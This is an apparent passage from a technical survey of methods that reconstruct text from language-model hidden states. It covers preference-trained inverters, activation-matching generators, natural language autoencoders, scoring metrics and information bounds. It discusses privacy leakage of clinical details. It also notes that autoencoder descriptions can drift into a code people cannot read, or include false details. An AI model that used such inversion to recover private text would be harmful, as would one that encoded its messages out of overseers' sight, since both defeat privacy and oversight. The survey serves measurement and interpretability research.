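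The highest-scoring candidate becomes the chosen text and the lowest-scoring one the rejected text. A heavily repetitive candidate can be rejected but not chosen. The researchers keep a pair only if the rewards differ by more than 0.2 and the chosen text's anchor F1 is at least as high as the rejected text's.

The inverter then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for fitting language models to people's preferences. Let z⁺ be the chosen text, z⁻ the rejected text and h the hidden state. Let π(z | h) be the probability that the inverter generates z from h, and π_ref the same probability for the frozen copy. The loss is:

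Δ(z) = log π(z | h) − log π_ref(z | h)

loss = −log σ(β · [Δ(z⁺) − Δ(z⁻)])

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start, the inverter and its copy are identical, so both Δ terms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen text by 2 and lowers that of the rejected text by 8, the difference between the two changes is 10. Multiplying by β gives 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can fall even when the chosen text becomes less likely. For example, the loss is also 0.31 if the chosen text's log-probability falls by 3 and the rejected text's falls by 13.

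After each round of training, the improved inverter generates new candidates and becomes the new reference copy. The researchers ran up to six rounds and used validation texts to choose the best one. Generating and scoring candidates took 755 GPU-hours across the whole study, about three times as many as the DPO training.

### Better answers and more repetition

The table shows the effect on a Qwen3-4B decoder that reconstructs text from layer-31 states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The overall score is the average of the gist and detail scores. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences are repeats.

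| | Supervised training only | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 |
| Share of repetitive outputs | 0.015 | 0.108 | 0.366 |
| Share of questions answered | 0.965 | 0.950 | 0.889 |
| Mean length in words | 29 | 41 | 48 |

The overall score rose by 60%, but by the end more than a third of the outputs were repetitive. Different inputs almost never produced identical outputs, so the inverter wasn't reusing a few stock texts.

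Qwen3-32B graded both this test and the training candidates, but scores also improved in a test with a different grader. GPT-4.1-mini, which had no role in the training, graded how well answers based on the reconstructions identified the intent of 250 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B decoded its own hidden states, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 after four rounds. Qwen3-32B still wrote the answers, so the test was only partly independent.

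The reward may encourage repetition, because it counts correct answers without measuring readability, and a longer text has more chances to include the answer. The rule against choosing heavily repetitive candidates still allows those just below its threshold. DPO may also contribute, because it doesn't constrain the chosen text's absolute probability, so probability can shift to texts that were neither chosen nor rejected. Zhao and colleagues document the repetition but don't separate these possible causes.

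Scores can improve without much repetition. When the same 4B decoder worked on states from Mistral Small 24B, one round raised its score from 0.411 to 0.503, and only 2% of outputs were repetitive. After five rounds, 30% were repetitive.

Preference training also made the decoder less accurate on some facts. On one-sentence clinical summaries, the 8B decoder's score for the patient's main complaint rose from 0.38 to 0.51 over four rounds. Its accuracy on the patient's age, counting answers within two years as correct, fell from 0.49 to 0.27, and its accuracy on sex fell from 0.96 to 0.70, the same as Qwen3-32B achieved with no text. The rewards rarely depended on age or sex.

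One summary described a 67-year-old, Mrs Wicks, who had trouble sleeping and had lost interest in her hobbies after her son's death. Before preference training, the inverter's reconstruction was mainly about difficulty swallowing. Afterwards, it correctly described low mood and loss of interest but called the patient "GD".

Another weakness is that preferences can provide little information about a fact that every candidate gets wrong. In 22.6% of the Wikipedia pairs, both texts had a detail score of zero. The 8B decoder's detail score on Wikipedia fell after one round on layer-31 states, and repetitive outputs accounted for about 70% of the decline.

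### Which part of the reward matters

To compare rewards, Zhao and colleagues trained separate Qwen3-4B inverters for one round each on the model's layer-27 states. They also trained a control with ordinary cross-entropy on the chosen texts, without the rejected ones.

| Training | Gist | Detail | Anchor F1 | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 | 0.008 |
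| Gist reward | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 | 0.031 |
| Detail reward | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 | 0.015 |
| Anchor reward | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 | 0.012 |
| 0.7 gist, 0.3 anchor | 0.344 | 0.400 | 0.228 | 0.013 |
| Standard mixture of all three | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 | 0.046 |
| Chosen texts only | 0.257 | 0.344 | 0.245 | 0.006 |

Rewarding gist alone gave the best gist and detail scores but the worst anchor F1. The standard mixture limited the loss of names and numbers, but anchor F1 still ended slightly below its starting value. A mixture of gist and anchor rewards did about as well with far less repetition, so the case for the standard mixture is weak.

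The control shows that training on better texts explains very little of the improvement in gist and detail, which came mostly from the contrast with the rejected texts. The chosen texts were the inverter's own outputs and already fairly likely, so imitating them changed little. Yet the control had the highest anchor F1 in the table and the least repetition, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who cares mainly about names and numbers.

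The gains from the standard mixture were stable across five random seeds, averaging 0.089 for gist and 0.070 for detail, with standard deviations of about 0.01.

BERTScore takes less compute than the gist reward, but it failed as a reward. Training on it left BERTScore almost unchanged and slightly lowered the gist and detail scores. Training on the gist reward raised the gist score by 0.109 but lowered BERTScore from 0.424 to 0.348. A reconstruction can therefore become more useful for answering questions as it becomes less similar to the original text.

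### Rewarding text whose own state matches

The comparison of hidden states that search-based inversion uses to test its candidates can also serve as a training reward. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, used it to train a copy of Qwen3.6-27B that takes a vector v and writes a text x. They call the trained copy a MAEM, short for Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel. Its reward is:

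s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

Here h_t(x) is the target model's layer-42 state at position t of the generated text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training began with 8 million supervised examples. Half paired a hidden state with the text that led up to it, as in ordinary inversion. The other half paired texts with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into simpler components. Reinforcement learning followed. The model generated eight texts for each vector, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Only the last 16 tokens of each text counted towards the reward, and each token after the eighth carried a small penalty. The reward did not depend on the original text, so the vector could be any direction, including one that no known text had produced.

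On 486 held-out states, a single generated text reached an average cosine of 0.76, and the best of eight reached 0.82. The best match in a search through 10 million tokens of web text averaged 0.57. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state from both vectors before computing the cosine, because all states share a large component that would otherwise inflate it.

Generated texts could score high without reproducing the original wording. One source text discussed the 2008–2009 financial crisis as a test of fund managers and ended with "Additionally". A generated text scored 0.81 against it by also ending with "Additionally", though it was about a data window that left out the 2020 pandemic recession. Another source text ended by saying that milk from different mothers "contained" something, and generated texts about bacteria in different mothers' guts scored 0.87 against it.

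Reproducing the original text in full would score 1, because its state would match exactly. But the test states came from as far as 511 tokens into a document, and outputs had at most 64 tokens, so the full original usually couldn't fit. Even when the original is short, only one position has to match, and texts with different facts can score close to 1. De Schamphelaere and colleagues say they deliberately departed from inverters that reproduce one source text. Each output is an example of text that produces a similar state, and anyone with the target model can verify the match by running the text through it.

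### Rewarding descriptions that can rebuild the state

A text can also carry enough information to rebuild a hidden state without producing a similar state itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together on this principle. A verbaliser V turns a hidden state h into a description z, and a reconstructor R estimates the state from the description. The loss is the squared distance between the two states:

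loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the process as a round trip from activation to text and back. In each training step, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to produce descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors, while regression improves the reconstructor.

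This loss does not require the description to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a code that people cannot read. In early runs that began with unmodified copies of the target model, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the hidden states after the first stage, and between 60% and 80% after the full training.

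A description could get a high reward by quoting the input, and descriptions do sometimes quote sentences from it. But a description has fewer than 500 tokens, and some training contexts were longer, so it couldn't always quote the whole input. A description can also do well without quoting. For example, if the reconstructor has learned which states go with Korean historical records, naming that subject alone brings its estimate closer to the actual state.

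The same reward allows false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative on other tests. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, the reconstructed state suffered most from losing true claims, then false claims related to the subject, then unrelated false claims. These differences were noisy, but they suggest that a wrong detail can still improve the reconstruction if it relates to the right subject.

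## How reconstructions are scored

Researchers score an inverter by comparing its output with the original text. Some measures count the words the two texts share, while others compare embeddings or use a language model to grade the reconstruction. The same output can score almost perfectly on one measure and zero on another.

An example from Rep2Text shows how much the measures can differ. The original passage, cut off at 16 tokens, was a Wikipedia title, "List of shipwrecks in September 1842", followed by the start of the article, "The list of ship". The inverter returned "List of shipwrecks in January 1840", followed by the same four words. It identified the kind of article but got the month and year wrong.

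| Measure | Score | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | the whole text |
| Per-position accuracy | 0.80 | the token at each position |
| Token F1 | 0.80 | single tokens in any order |
| BLEU | 0.53 | runs of one to four tokens |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.80 | single words in any order |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | pairs of neighbouring words |
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | the longest shared sequence |
| BERTScore | 0.99 | embeddings of single tokens |
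| Structure rating | 0.80 | grammar and sentence pattern |
| Entity rating | 0.80 | people, places and organisations |
| Topic rating | 1.00 | subject |
| Anchor F1 | 0 | proper nouns and numbers |

Zhao and colleagues published the ROUGE scores, the BERTScore and the three ratings. The other scores come from counting, assuming each word is one token and the month and year are the only anchors.

### Whole texts and single positions

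Exact match is the strictest measure:

exact match = texts reproduced without any error / all test texts

The shipwreck passage adds nothing to the exact-match score, just like a reconstruction about an unrelated subject. A harmless error also counts as a failure. In a 384-token message that Dong and colleagues recovered by search, one "ex-boyfriend" became "ex-boy boyfriend". No reader would misunderstand it, but that error alone rules out an exact match.

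Exact match also falls quickly as texts get longer. If an inverter gets each token right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reproduces 45% of 26-token texts perfectly but almost no 1,000-token texts. Real errors cluster in the harder texts, so more texts are reproduced perfectly than this calculation predicts. On instructions averaging 26 tokens, Dong and colleagues' T5-base inverter had a token F1 of 97 out of 100 and reproduced 61% of the texts exactly. On much longer medical prompts, their best search-based attack had a token F1 of almost 98 and an exact match of zero.

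Per-position accuracy gives partial credit. For an original of N tokens, it is:

accuracy = (1/N) · Σ [x̂_i = x_i]

The bracket is 1 if the reconstruction has the right token at position i and 0 otherwise. In the shipwreck pair, eight of the ten words are in the right place. But if the inverter had put "A" in front of the reconstruction, every word would have shifted one place and the accuracy would have been zero. Per-position accuracy therefore suits linear probes and searches, which produce one token for each hidden state, better than decoders that generate text freely.

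### Counting shared words

Token F1 doesn't depend on position. Let n be the number of tokens that the two texts share, where a repeated token counts as often as it occurs in both. Then:

precision P = n / tokens in the reconstruction

recall R = n / tokens in the original

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The shipwreck texts share eight of ten words, so P, R and F1 are all 0.8. Six of the eight are "list" (twice), "of" (twice), "in" and "the". Common words like these can raise the score of a reconstruction that has lost every identifying detail.

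ROUGE-1 applies the same formula to words, which gives 8/10. ROUGE-2 applies it to pairs of neighbouring words. The two shipwreck texts have nine pairs each and share six: "list of" twice, and "of shipwrecks", "shipwrecks in", "the list" and "of ship" once each. ROUGE-2 is therefore 6/9. The other three pairs each contain at least one of the two wrong words, which are next to each other.

ROUGE-L replaces n with the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that sequence contains all eight shared words. The measures differ more when the word order changes. If "Alice likes Bob" is reconstructed as "Bob likes Alice", ROUGE-1 is 1, ROUGE-2 is 0 and ROUGE-L is 1/3.

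BLEU combines runs of different lengths. Let p₁ to p₄ be the shares of the reconstruction's runs of one, two, three and four tokens that also occur in the original. With c tokens in the reconstruction and r in the original:

BLEU = min(1, exp(1 − r/c)) · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The first factor lowers the score of a reconstruction that is shorter than the original. For the shipwreck pair, this factor is 1 and the four shares are 8/10, 6/9, 4/8 and 2/7, so BLEU is 0.53. Two neighbouring errors lower BLEU much more than ROUGE-1 because they break most of the longer runs. On a short text, BLEU can be zero even when many words are right, because one share of zero makes the product zero. Some software adds a small correction to prevent this.

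All these measures depend on wording. Dong and colleagues use BLEU and ROUGE to measure similarity in meaning, but "Doors are unlocked from 9 a.m." would score zero on both against "The museum opens at nine" because the two sentences share no words.

Scores also depend on how text is split and how repeated words are counted. If repeated words count only once, the shipwreck pair's F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.75. Llama 3's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 1842 becomes "184" and "2", while 1840 becomes "184" and "0", and part of the wrong year counts as correct. On states from Mistral 7B, Rep2Text beat Vec2Text's first guess by only 0.03 on ROUGE-1 but by 0.11 on token F1. With identical counting rules the two leads would have been equal, so the difference must come from how the scores were computed.

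Measures can also disagree because errors are spread differently across texts. Dong and colleagues ran two search-based attacks on hidden states from layer 8 of Llama 2 7B. Embedding Recovery adjusts the input vectors freely, while Token Basis Selection builds them from a fixed set of directions. Embedding Recovery had the higher token F1 (87.9 against 82.6), but it reproduced 6% of the texts exactly, against 48% for Token Basis Selection.

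Embedding Recovery left small errors in nearly every text, such as "två017" for "2/2/2017". Token Basis Selection reconstructed about half the texts exactly, so its average F1 on the rest must have been about 66. Which attack is better depends on whether a few wrong tokens matter.

### Comparing embeddings

Embedding measures are meant to recognise similar meaning in different words. One common choice passes both texts through a sentence embedding model e and takes the cosine of the angle between the resulting vectors:

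similarity = e(x) · e(x̂) / (‖e(x)‖ · ‖e(x̂)‖)

Embedding similarity is 1 for identical texts, but useless reconstructions can score well above zero. Dong and colleagues tested an older search-based attack that recovered no correct tokens, yet its output had a similarity of 0.44. Their own inverter for Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.94 on coding prompts with a token F1 of only 60 and a BLEU of 21, both out of 100. An embedding model places texts on the same subject close together, so a high similarity mainly shows that the reconstruction has the right subject and is weak evidence that any particular name or number is correct.

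BERTScore compares the texts token by token. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding words. If u_i are the embeddings of the original's N tokens and v_j those of the reconstruction's M tokens, then:

R = (1/N) · Σ_i max_j cos(u_i, v_j)

P = (1/M) · Σ_j max_i cos(u_i, v_j)

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

The metric matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. "September" has no exact match in the shipwreck reconstruction, but "January" fills the same place in a nearly identical sentence, so their embeddings are probably close. The two errors together lower the score by only 0.01.

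BERTScore can stay high when a reconstruction shares the original's form but gets almost all the facts wrong. In Rep2Text, the inverter reconstructed the opening of a biography of Alessandro Guiccioli (March 5, 1843 – October 3, 1922) as the opening of one of Gustave de Beaumont (March 1, 1840 – March 2, 1921). The reconstruction scored 0.09 on ROUGE-1 and 0.83 on BERTScore. The inverter also reconstructed the specifications of a television receiver chip as those of a different device. That reconstruction had a BERTScore of 0.62, although the judge model gave it zero for both structure and entities.

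Because raw scores bunch together at the top of the scale, some researchers rescale them with a baseline b, the typical score of unrelated sentences:

rescaled score = (BERTScore − b) / (1 − b)

If the baseline is 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 is rescaled to 0.5. Zhao and colleagues rescaled their scores in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, so one inverter's average of 0.42 can't be compared with a raw score.

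### Ratings by a judge model

In Rep2Text, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate each reconstruction against its original from 0 to 5 on structure, entities (people, places and organisations) and topic, then divided each rating by 5. A 5 for structure requires the same words in the same order, and a 4 allows the same pattern with different names.

Dates aren't on the list of entities, which may be why the shipwreck reconstruction still got 4 out of 5. But the judge also gave full marks for entities to two reconstructions that named the wrong people. One changed "Rob James may refer to" to "Mark Jones may refer to" and had the wrong name in all three places where a name occurred. The other turned a discography of Tyler, the Creator into one of Metro Boomin. The shipwreck reconstruction scored lower than both, even though it had no wrong names.

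The judge's instructions partly explain this. A score of 5 requires all the key entities, but the judge must also look for "equivalent entities in corresponding roles", which would include one musician in place of another. A high entity rating can therefore mean that the inverter recovered the kind of entity and its place in the sentence, but not its name.

Zhao and colleagues checked the ratings against human judgement by having five student volunteers rate reconstructions of 200 Wikipedia passages with the same instructions. In a smaller check, one graduate student rated reconstructions of clinical notes.

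| | Structure | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, five volunteers | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Clinical notes, one student | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Clinical notes, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

On Wikipedia, the model's ratings were 0.19 too low for structure and slightly too high for entities and topic. Only the structure gap exceeded the reported spread of the human ratings, which was 0.13 for structure and topic and 0.21 for entities. On the clinical notes, the model's topic rating was 0.21 too high, but this is weak evidence because there was only one rater.

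Similar averages don't show that people and the model agreed about individual texts. A judge that is too generous with half the texts and too harsh with the rest could still have the right average. The Wikipedia sample also seems to have been unusually hard. GPT-4.1-mini's topic ratings averaged 0.72 on it, while its averages in the main comparison of 16-token passages ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether people would confirm the higher ratings.

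### Names, numbers and questions

Anchor F1 tests the details that the other measures tend to miss. Zhao and colleagues use a program that labels parts of speech to pick out proper nouns and numbers, convert them to lower case and remove repeats. If A is the set of anchors in the original and Â the set in the reconstruction:

anchor F1 = 2 · |A ∩ Â| / (|A| + |Â|)

For the shipwreck pair, A is {september, 1842} and Â is {january, 1840}, so the score is zero. But if the program also labelled the capitalised "List" as a proper noun, the texts would share one of three anchors and the score would be 0.33.

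Matching is literal, so "9" doesn't match "nine" and a nickname doesn't match a full name. The score doesn't depend on the anchors' roles, so a reconstruction that swaps buyer and seller can still score 1. The score is undefined for texts without anchors, and Zhao and colleagues leave these out of the average.

Their question scores measure whether someone could use the reconstruction in place of the original, and also served as rewards in preference training. A model called the interpreter answers the questions using only the reconstruction. The grader has the original and the answer but not the reconstruction.

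The grading is stricter about facts than Rep2Text's entity rating, because a wrong name or date scores 0 even if it is the right kind of name or date. But the score depends heavily on the question. The interpreter would answer "January" and score 0 if asked which month the shipwreck list covers, but would answer "shipwrecks" and score 1 if asked what the list records.

Each text has only one question about its gist and one about a detail. A test passage about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards gives the date, venue and host, but its detail question asks only for the ceremony's number in the series. A reconstruction with "53rd" and everything else correct would score zero on detail. A language model wrote the questions from the texts, and Zhao and colleagues did not separately verify that each text supported its answer. Averaging over many texts reduces the effect of an unlucky question,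 but a single text's score is unreliable.

The interpreter and the grader also introduce errors. The interpreter is told to always give its best guess, so it can score points from general knowledge when the reconstruction contains little information. Even a perfect reconstruction can lose points, because the interpreter's answers averaged only 0.85 when it had to choose a category of harm for harmful requests given their original text.

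The choice of grader probably matters less, at least among strong models. Zhao and colleagues had five models grade the same 2,000 answers. The rank correlation between each pair of the three strongest was 0.87 to 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. These correlations don't show whether people would agree with the models, or whether one model gives consistently higher marks than another.

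Preference training for gist improved the answers but lowered both BERTScore and anchor F1, so without question scores it would have seemed to make the inverter worse.

### Why papers can't be ranked by their scores

Inverters can't be reliably ranked by their published token F1 or ROUGE scores, because these come from different tests, even where the hidden-state setting is the same. Dong and colleagues count matching tokens, using Llama 3's tokenizer, while Rep2Text's ROUGE counts matching whole words. The 16-token shipwreck passage has only ten words.

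The texts also differ in length and predictability. Dong and colleagues used instructions of up to 63 tokens in one comparison and medical and coding prompts of up to 4,112 tokens in another. Rep2Text used Wikipedia passages of 8 to 64 tokens. Wikipedia articles often repeat their title in the first sentence, so an inverter that recovers "2017 NCAA Division I" in the title can repeat it a few words later and get credit twice. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* weights six kinds of text equally in its average, from news to chat messages, so its overall score depends on that mixture.

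Limits on output length also affect scores. Suppose an inverter reproduces a ten-word text perfectly and then adds ten more words. Recall is 1 but precision is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67. If the experimenter stops generation after ten words, the same inverter scores 1. A limit shorter than the original text can lower the score because it caps recall. For long prompts, Dong and colleagues allowed outputs of up to 4,096 tokens so that the inverter could finish, which also allowed it to add extra text.

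A fair comparison requires running both inverters on the same hidden states and scoring the outputs with the same code, as Zhao and colleagues did when they retrained Vec2Text. A large gap between scores from different papers can still be informative if the differences in the tests are too small to explain it, or would favour the lower-scoring system.

### Matching the measure to the question

Exact match is the natural measure of exact recovery on short texts. On long texts it is nearly always zero, so BLEU or per-position accuracy better shows how close the reconstruction is in wording and order. Token F1 is useful when the words matter more than their order, but a reconstruction can score high on it and still get every name wrong.

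The most direct test of meaning is to answer questions about the original text using only the reconstruction, provided that the questions cover the facts a reader would need. Embedding similarity and topic ratings require less preparation and can show whether an inverter recovers the general subject, but not whether a particular claim in the reconstruction matches the original.

No single score measures privacy, because the secret may be a patient's name or the fact that the patient is ill. Anchor F1 helps with names and numbers, while asking about the illness can reveal a leak even if the reconstruction has none of the original wording. For clinical summaries, Zhao and colleagues scored each attribute separately. They accepted either the first or the last name and allowed two wrong letters in surnames of six letters or more. This tolerance suits privacy scoring because a slightly misspelt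 surname can still identify someone. They also counted invented names separately from missing ones, because an invented name can mislead anyone relying on the reconstruction.

An average score can also hide the worst leaks. With Mistral 7B as the target model, Rep2Text's ROUGE-1 averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23 across texts. In the published 16-token examples, the inverter recovered a sentence about venomous snails word for word but only one correct name from a list of actors. A privacy test should also report how many texts the inverter recovers almost completely, because an average score doesn't protect a person whose text is recovered word for word.

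## What a reconstruction shows about the hidden state

An inverter can get a word right by extracting it from the hidden state or by predicting it from general patterns of text that its decoder has learned. A reconstruction score counts both equally, so researchers have to estimate how much of the score prediction alone could explain before they draw conclusions about the state.

### Evidence from the state and expectations about text

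Bayes' rule describes how the two combine. For a text x and an observed state h:

p(x | h) = p(h | x) · p(x) / p(h)

The prior, p(x), is the probability of the text before anyone looks at the state. The likelihood, p(h | x), measures how well the text accounts for the state. A given text always produces the same state, and different texts almost surely produce different states, so only one text fits exactly. An inverter that could compute the exact likelihood would find that text whatever its prior. A trained inverter only roughly approximates the likelihood, so many texts seem to fit, and its prior strongly influences which one it writes.

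Suppose an inverter has written "The museum in", and its prior for the next word is 90% London, 9% Oslo and 1% Bergen. It has learned to detect Norwegian cities in the state but can't tell them apart, so it treats the state as 20 times as likely if the city is Oslo or Bergen than if it is London. Multiplying the priors by these likelihoods and rescaling gives 62% for Oslo, 31% for London and 7% for Bergen. The inverter will write "Oslo" whether the museum is in Oslo or Bergen. If Oslo is correct, the reconstruction contains the right name, but only the fact that the city is Norwegian came from the state.

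A guess can even score well with no evidence from the state. For example, a program that always outputs "John Smith (born May 1, 1950) is an American actor and writer" would share seven words with a 17-word passage from Phil LaMarr's Wikipedia biography, which ends "is an American actor, voice actor, comedian and writer". Its F1 would be 0.48, about the same as Rep2Text's average token F1 on 16-token passages. The program would score zero on the museum sentence, so a single good reconstruction is weak evidence and an average over varied texts is better.

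More often, an inverter gets some information from the state and fills in the rest from its prior. Zhao and colleagues compared Rep2Text with Vec2Text on several passages, including one that introduces a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards. Vec2Text changed "37th" to "59th" and the number of films from 18 to eight, yet its token F1 was 0.91. Wikipedia has many lists with this wording, so an inverter that recovers the kind of list from the state can fill in most of the words from its prior.

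### Training on the wrong pairs

The score of the inverter that Zhao and colleagues trained on states paired with unrelated texts shows how well an inverter can do from its prior alone. They trained another inverter to write each passage with its words in reverse order. For the museum sentence, the correct output would be "mornings Sunday on nine at opens Oslo in museum The". All the inverters took states from Mistral 7B as input and used a frozen Llama 3.2 3B as the decoder.

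| | Correct pairs | Reversed words | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.477 | 0.423 | 0.091 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.474 | 0.410 | 0.076 |
| BERTScore | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.396 |

The low scores with unrelated texts support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that Rep2Text doesn't rely on the prior alone. They are also a baseline for the other scores. An inverter here gets a BERTScore of 0.4 without any useful information from the state, so that score isn't evidence of partial success.

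The prior may account for more than 0.091 of the 0.477. It becomes much more useful once the state has narrowed down the kind of text, as in the Academy Awards example, and random pairing removes that help. A stricter control would pair each state with another text of the same kind, such as a different actor's biography. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of systems that turn brain recordings into text, gives the general principle that the information a control keeps and removes has to match the alternative explanation.

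Reversing the words tests a narrower explanation, that the decoder mostly continues sentences naturally. English word order is little help in predicting what comes after "mornings Sunday on", but token F1 fell by only 0.054. The decoder could still use patterns it had learned about which words tend to occur together. Reversal may also have made one part of the task easier, because the inverter then starts with the last word, whose embedding was the starting point of the state.

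Replacing the state with random numbers is an easier control to run because it needs no new training. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* warns that such inputs can be unlike anything the decoder was trained on, so failure on noise is, by itself, weak evidence that the decoder normally uses specific information in its input. Swapping real states between test texts would avoid this problem.

Swapping also reveals words that a decoder tends to produce for any input. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a check of this kind on descriptions of how fine-tuned models differ from their originals. Each fine-tuned model had a target word that a correct description should mention. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was not the target. A high hit rate for "book" is therefore much weaker evidence than the same rate for a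 word that rarely appears by mistake.

### A floor and a ceiling

When researchers score a reconstruction by answering questions from it, they can measure the prior's contribution directly by asking the same questions without any text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues call this score the floor. The ceiling is the score with the original text. Together they show how much of the possible improvement a reconstruction achieves:

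share of the gap = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The table shows this formula applied to their results for harmful requests and clinical summaries. Llama 3.1 8B produced the reconstructions by decoding its own layer-31 states after four rounds of preference training.

| Question | No text | Reconstruction | Original text | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of the request | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
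| Category of harm | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Patient's main complaint | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Patient's age | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Patient's sex | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The reconstructions score close to the ceiling on the category of harm but no better than guessing on the patient's sex. The raw scores for the two are similar because guessing scores higher on sex than on category.

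The floors probably reflect how the test sets were built. The 250 clinical summaries describe ten fictional patients, with 25 summaries each. If seven of the ten patients are the same sex, always guessing that sex scores 0.70. The harmful requests are split evenly across ten categories, so a constant answer would be exactly right 10% of the time. The grader gives partial credit for related categories, which may explain why the floor is 0.26 rather than 0.10.

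A floor applies only to the kind of text it was measured on. When Zhao and colleagues extended Rep2Text to 256-token passages, they compared the BERTScore of 0.63 with the 0.40 from random pairing, which came from 16-token passages and a different target model. Longer texts offer more candidates for each token's closest match, so unrelated long texts may well score above 0.40.

### Room for the text in one vector

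A single vector is large enough to hold a short passage, so lack of space does not explain the errors in single-state inversion of such passages. Sixteen tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 carry at most 271 bits, and a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold about 240 times as much.

More generally, choosing one token from a vocabulary of |V| takes log₂ |V| bits, so the number of tokens L that fit in a vector of d numbers with b bits each is limited:

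L ≤ d · b / log₂ |V|

The theoretical limit for this vector is about 3,860 tokens, but a decoder may not be able to use every bit. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much a real decoder can use. They kept Llama 3.1 8B frozen and adjusted one input vector for each text until the model could reproduce that text from it.

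A single vector was enough to reconstruct up to 1,568 tokens from old books, with at least 99% of the tokens correct when the model received the correct preceding tokens. The limit was the same for fan fiction published after the model's release, so memorisation of the books can't explain the result. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits the vector contributed by comparing the model's cross-entropy on each text with and without it. The average was 4,866 bits for the books and 4,541 for the random words. Because prose is partly predictable, a similar number of bits was enough to reconstruct a longer text.

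These experiments show that a vector of this width can hold far more than a 16-token passage, in a form that a frozen Llama model can decode. But Kuratov and colleagues optimised each vector for that decoder, whereas a hidden state is a by-product of predicting the next token. An inverter also has to learn one mapping that works for every text. Rep2Text's errors on short passages must come from how the state encodes the text or from the inverter's failure to decode it.

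### A lower bound on the information

An inverter's cross-entropy gives a more direct estimate of how much information the state contains about the text. Mutual information measures how much knowing the state h reduces uncertainty about the text X:

I(X; h) = H(X) − H(X | h)

The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify a text X from a given source. The conditional entropy H(X | h) is the average number still needed by someone who has the hidden state h and uses it perfectly.

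No one knows the perfect probabilities p(x | h), but an inverter provides an approximation, q(x | h). Its cross-entropy, summed over all the tokens of a text and averaged over texts, is:

CE = −E[log₂ q(x | h)] = H(X | h) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the inverter's probabilities are from the perfect ones, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as H(X | h). Replacing H(X | h) with it in the definition gives a lower bound:

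I(X; h) ≥ H(X) − CE

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) credits the bound to Barber and Agakov. The bound is exact when q equals p, as *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) notes. A better inverter has lower cross-entropy and gives a tighter bound.

The bound is hard to calculate because nobody knows H(X), the true entropy of Wikipedia text. Poole and colleagues point out that the bound can still compare two representations of the same texts, since H(X) is the same for both and cancels out. But if one inverter is better trained than the other, its representation will get a higher bound even when both contain equal information.

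The entropy of the input text can also be estimated from the cross-entropy of a language model that has no access to the state. This estimate is too high unless the model is perfect, so subtracting the inverter's cross-entropy from it doesn't guarantee a lower bound on the information the state carries about the text. The state can seem more informative than it is because the language model is weak, or less informative because the inverter is weak.

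Rep2Text reports a loss per token of 3.078 for unrelated pairs and 1.329 for correct ones. Dividing by 0.693 to convert to bits, then multiplying by the 16 tokens in a passage, gives about 71 bits per passage without useful information from the state and 31 bits with it. By this rough estimate, the inverter got about 40 bits from the state, a little over half of the information needed to specify the passage.

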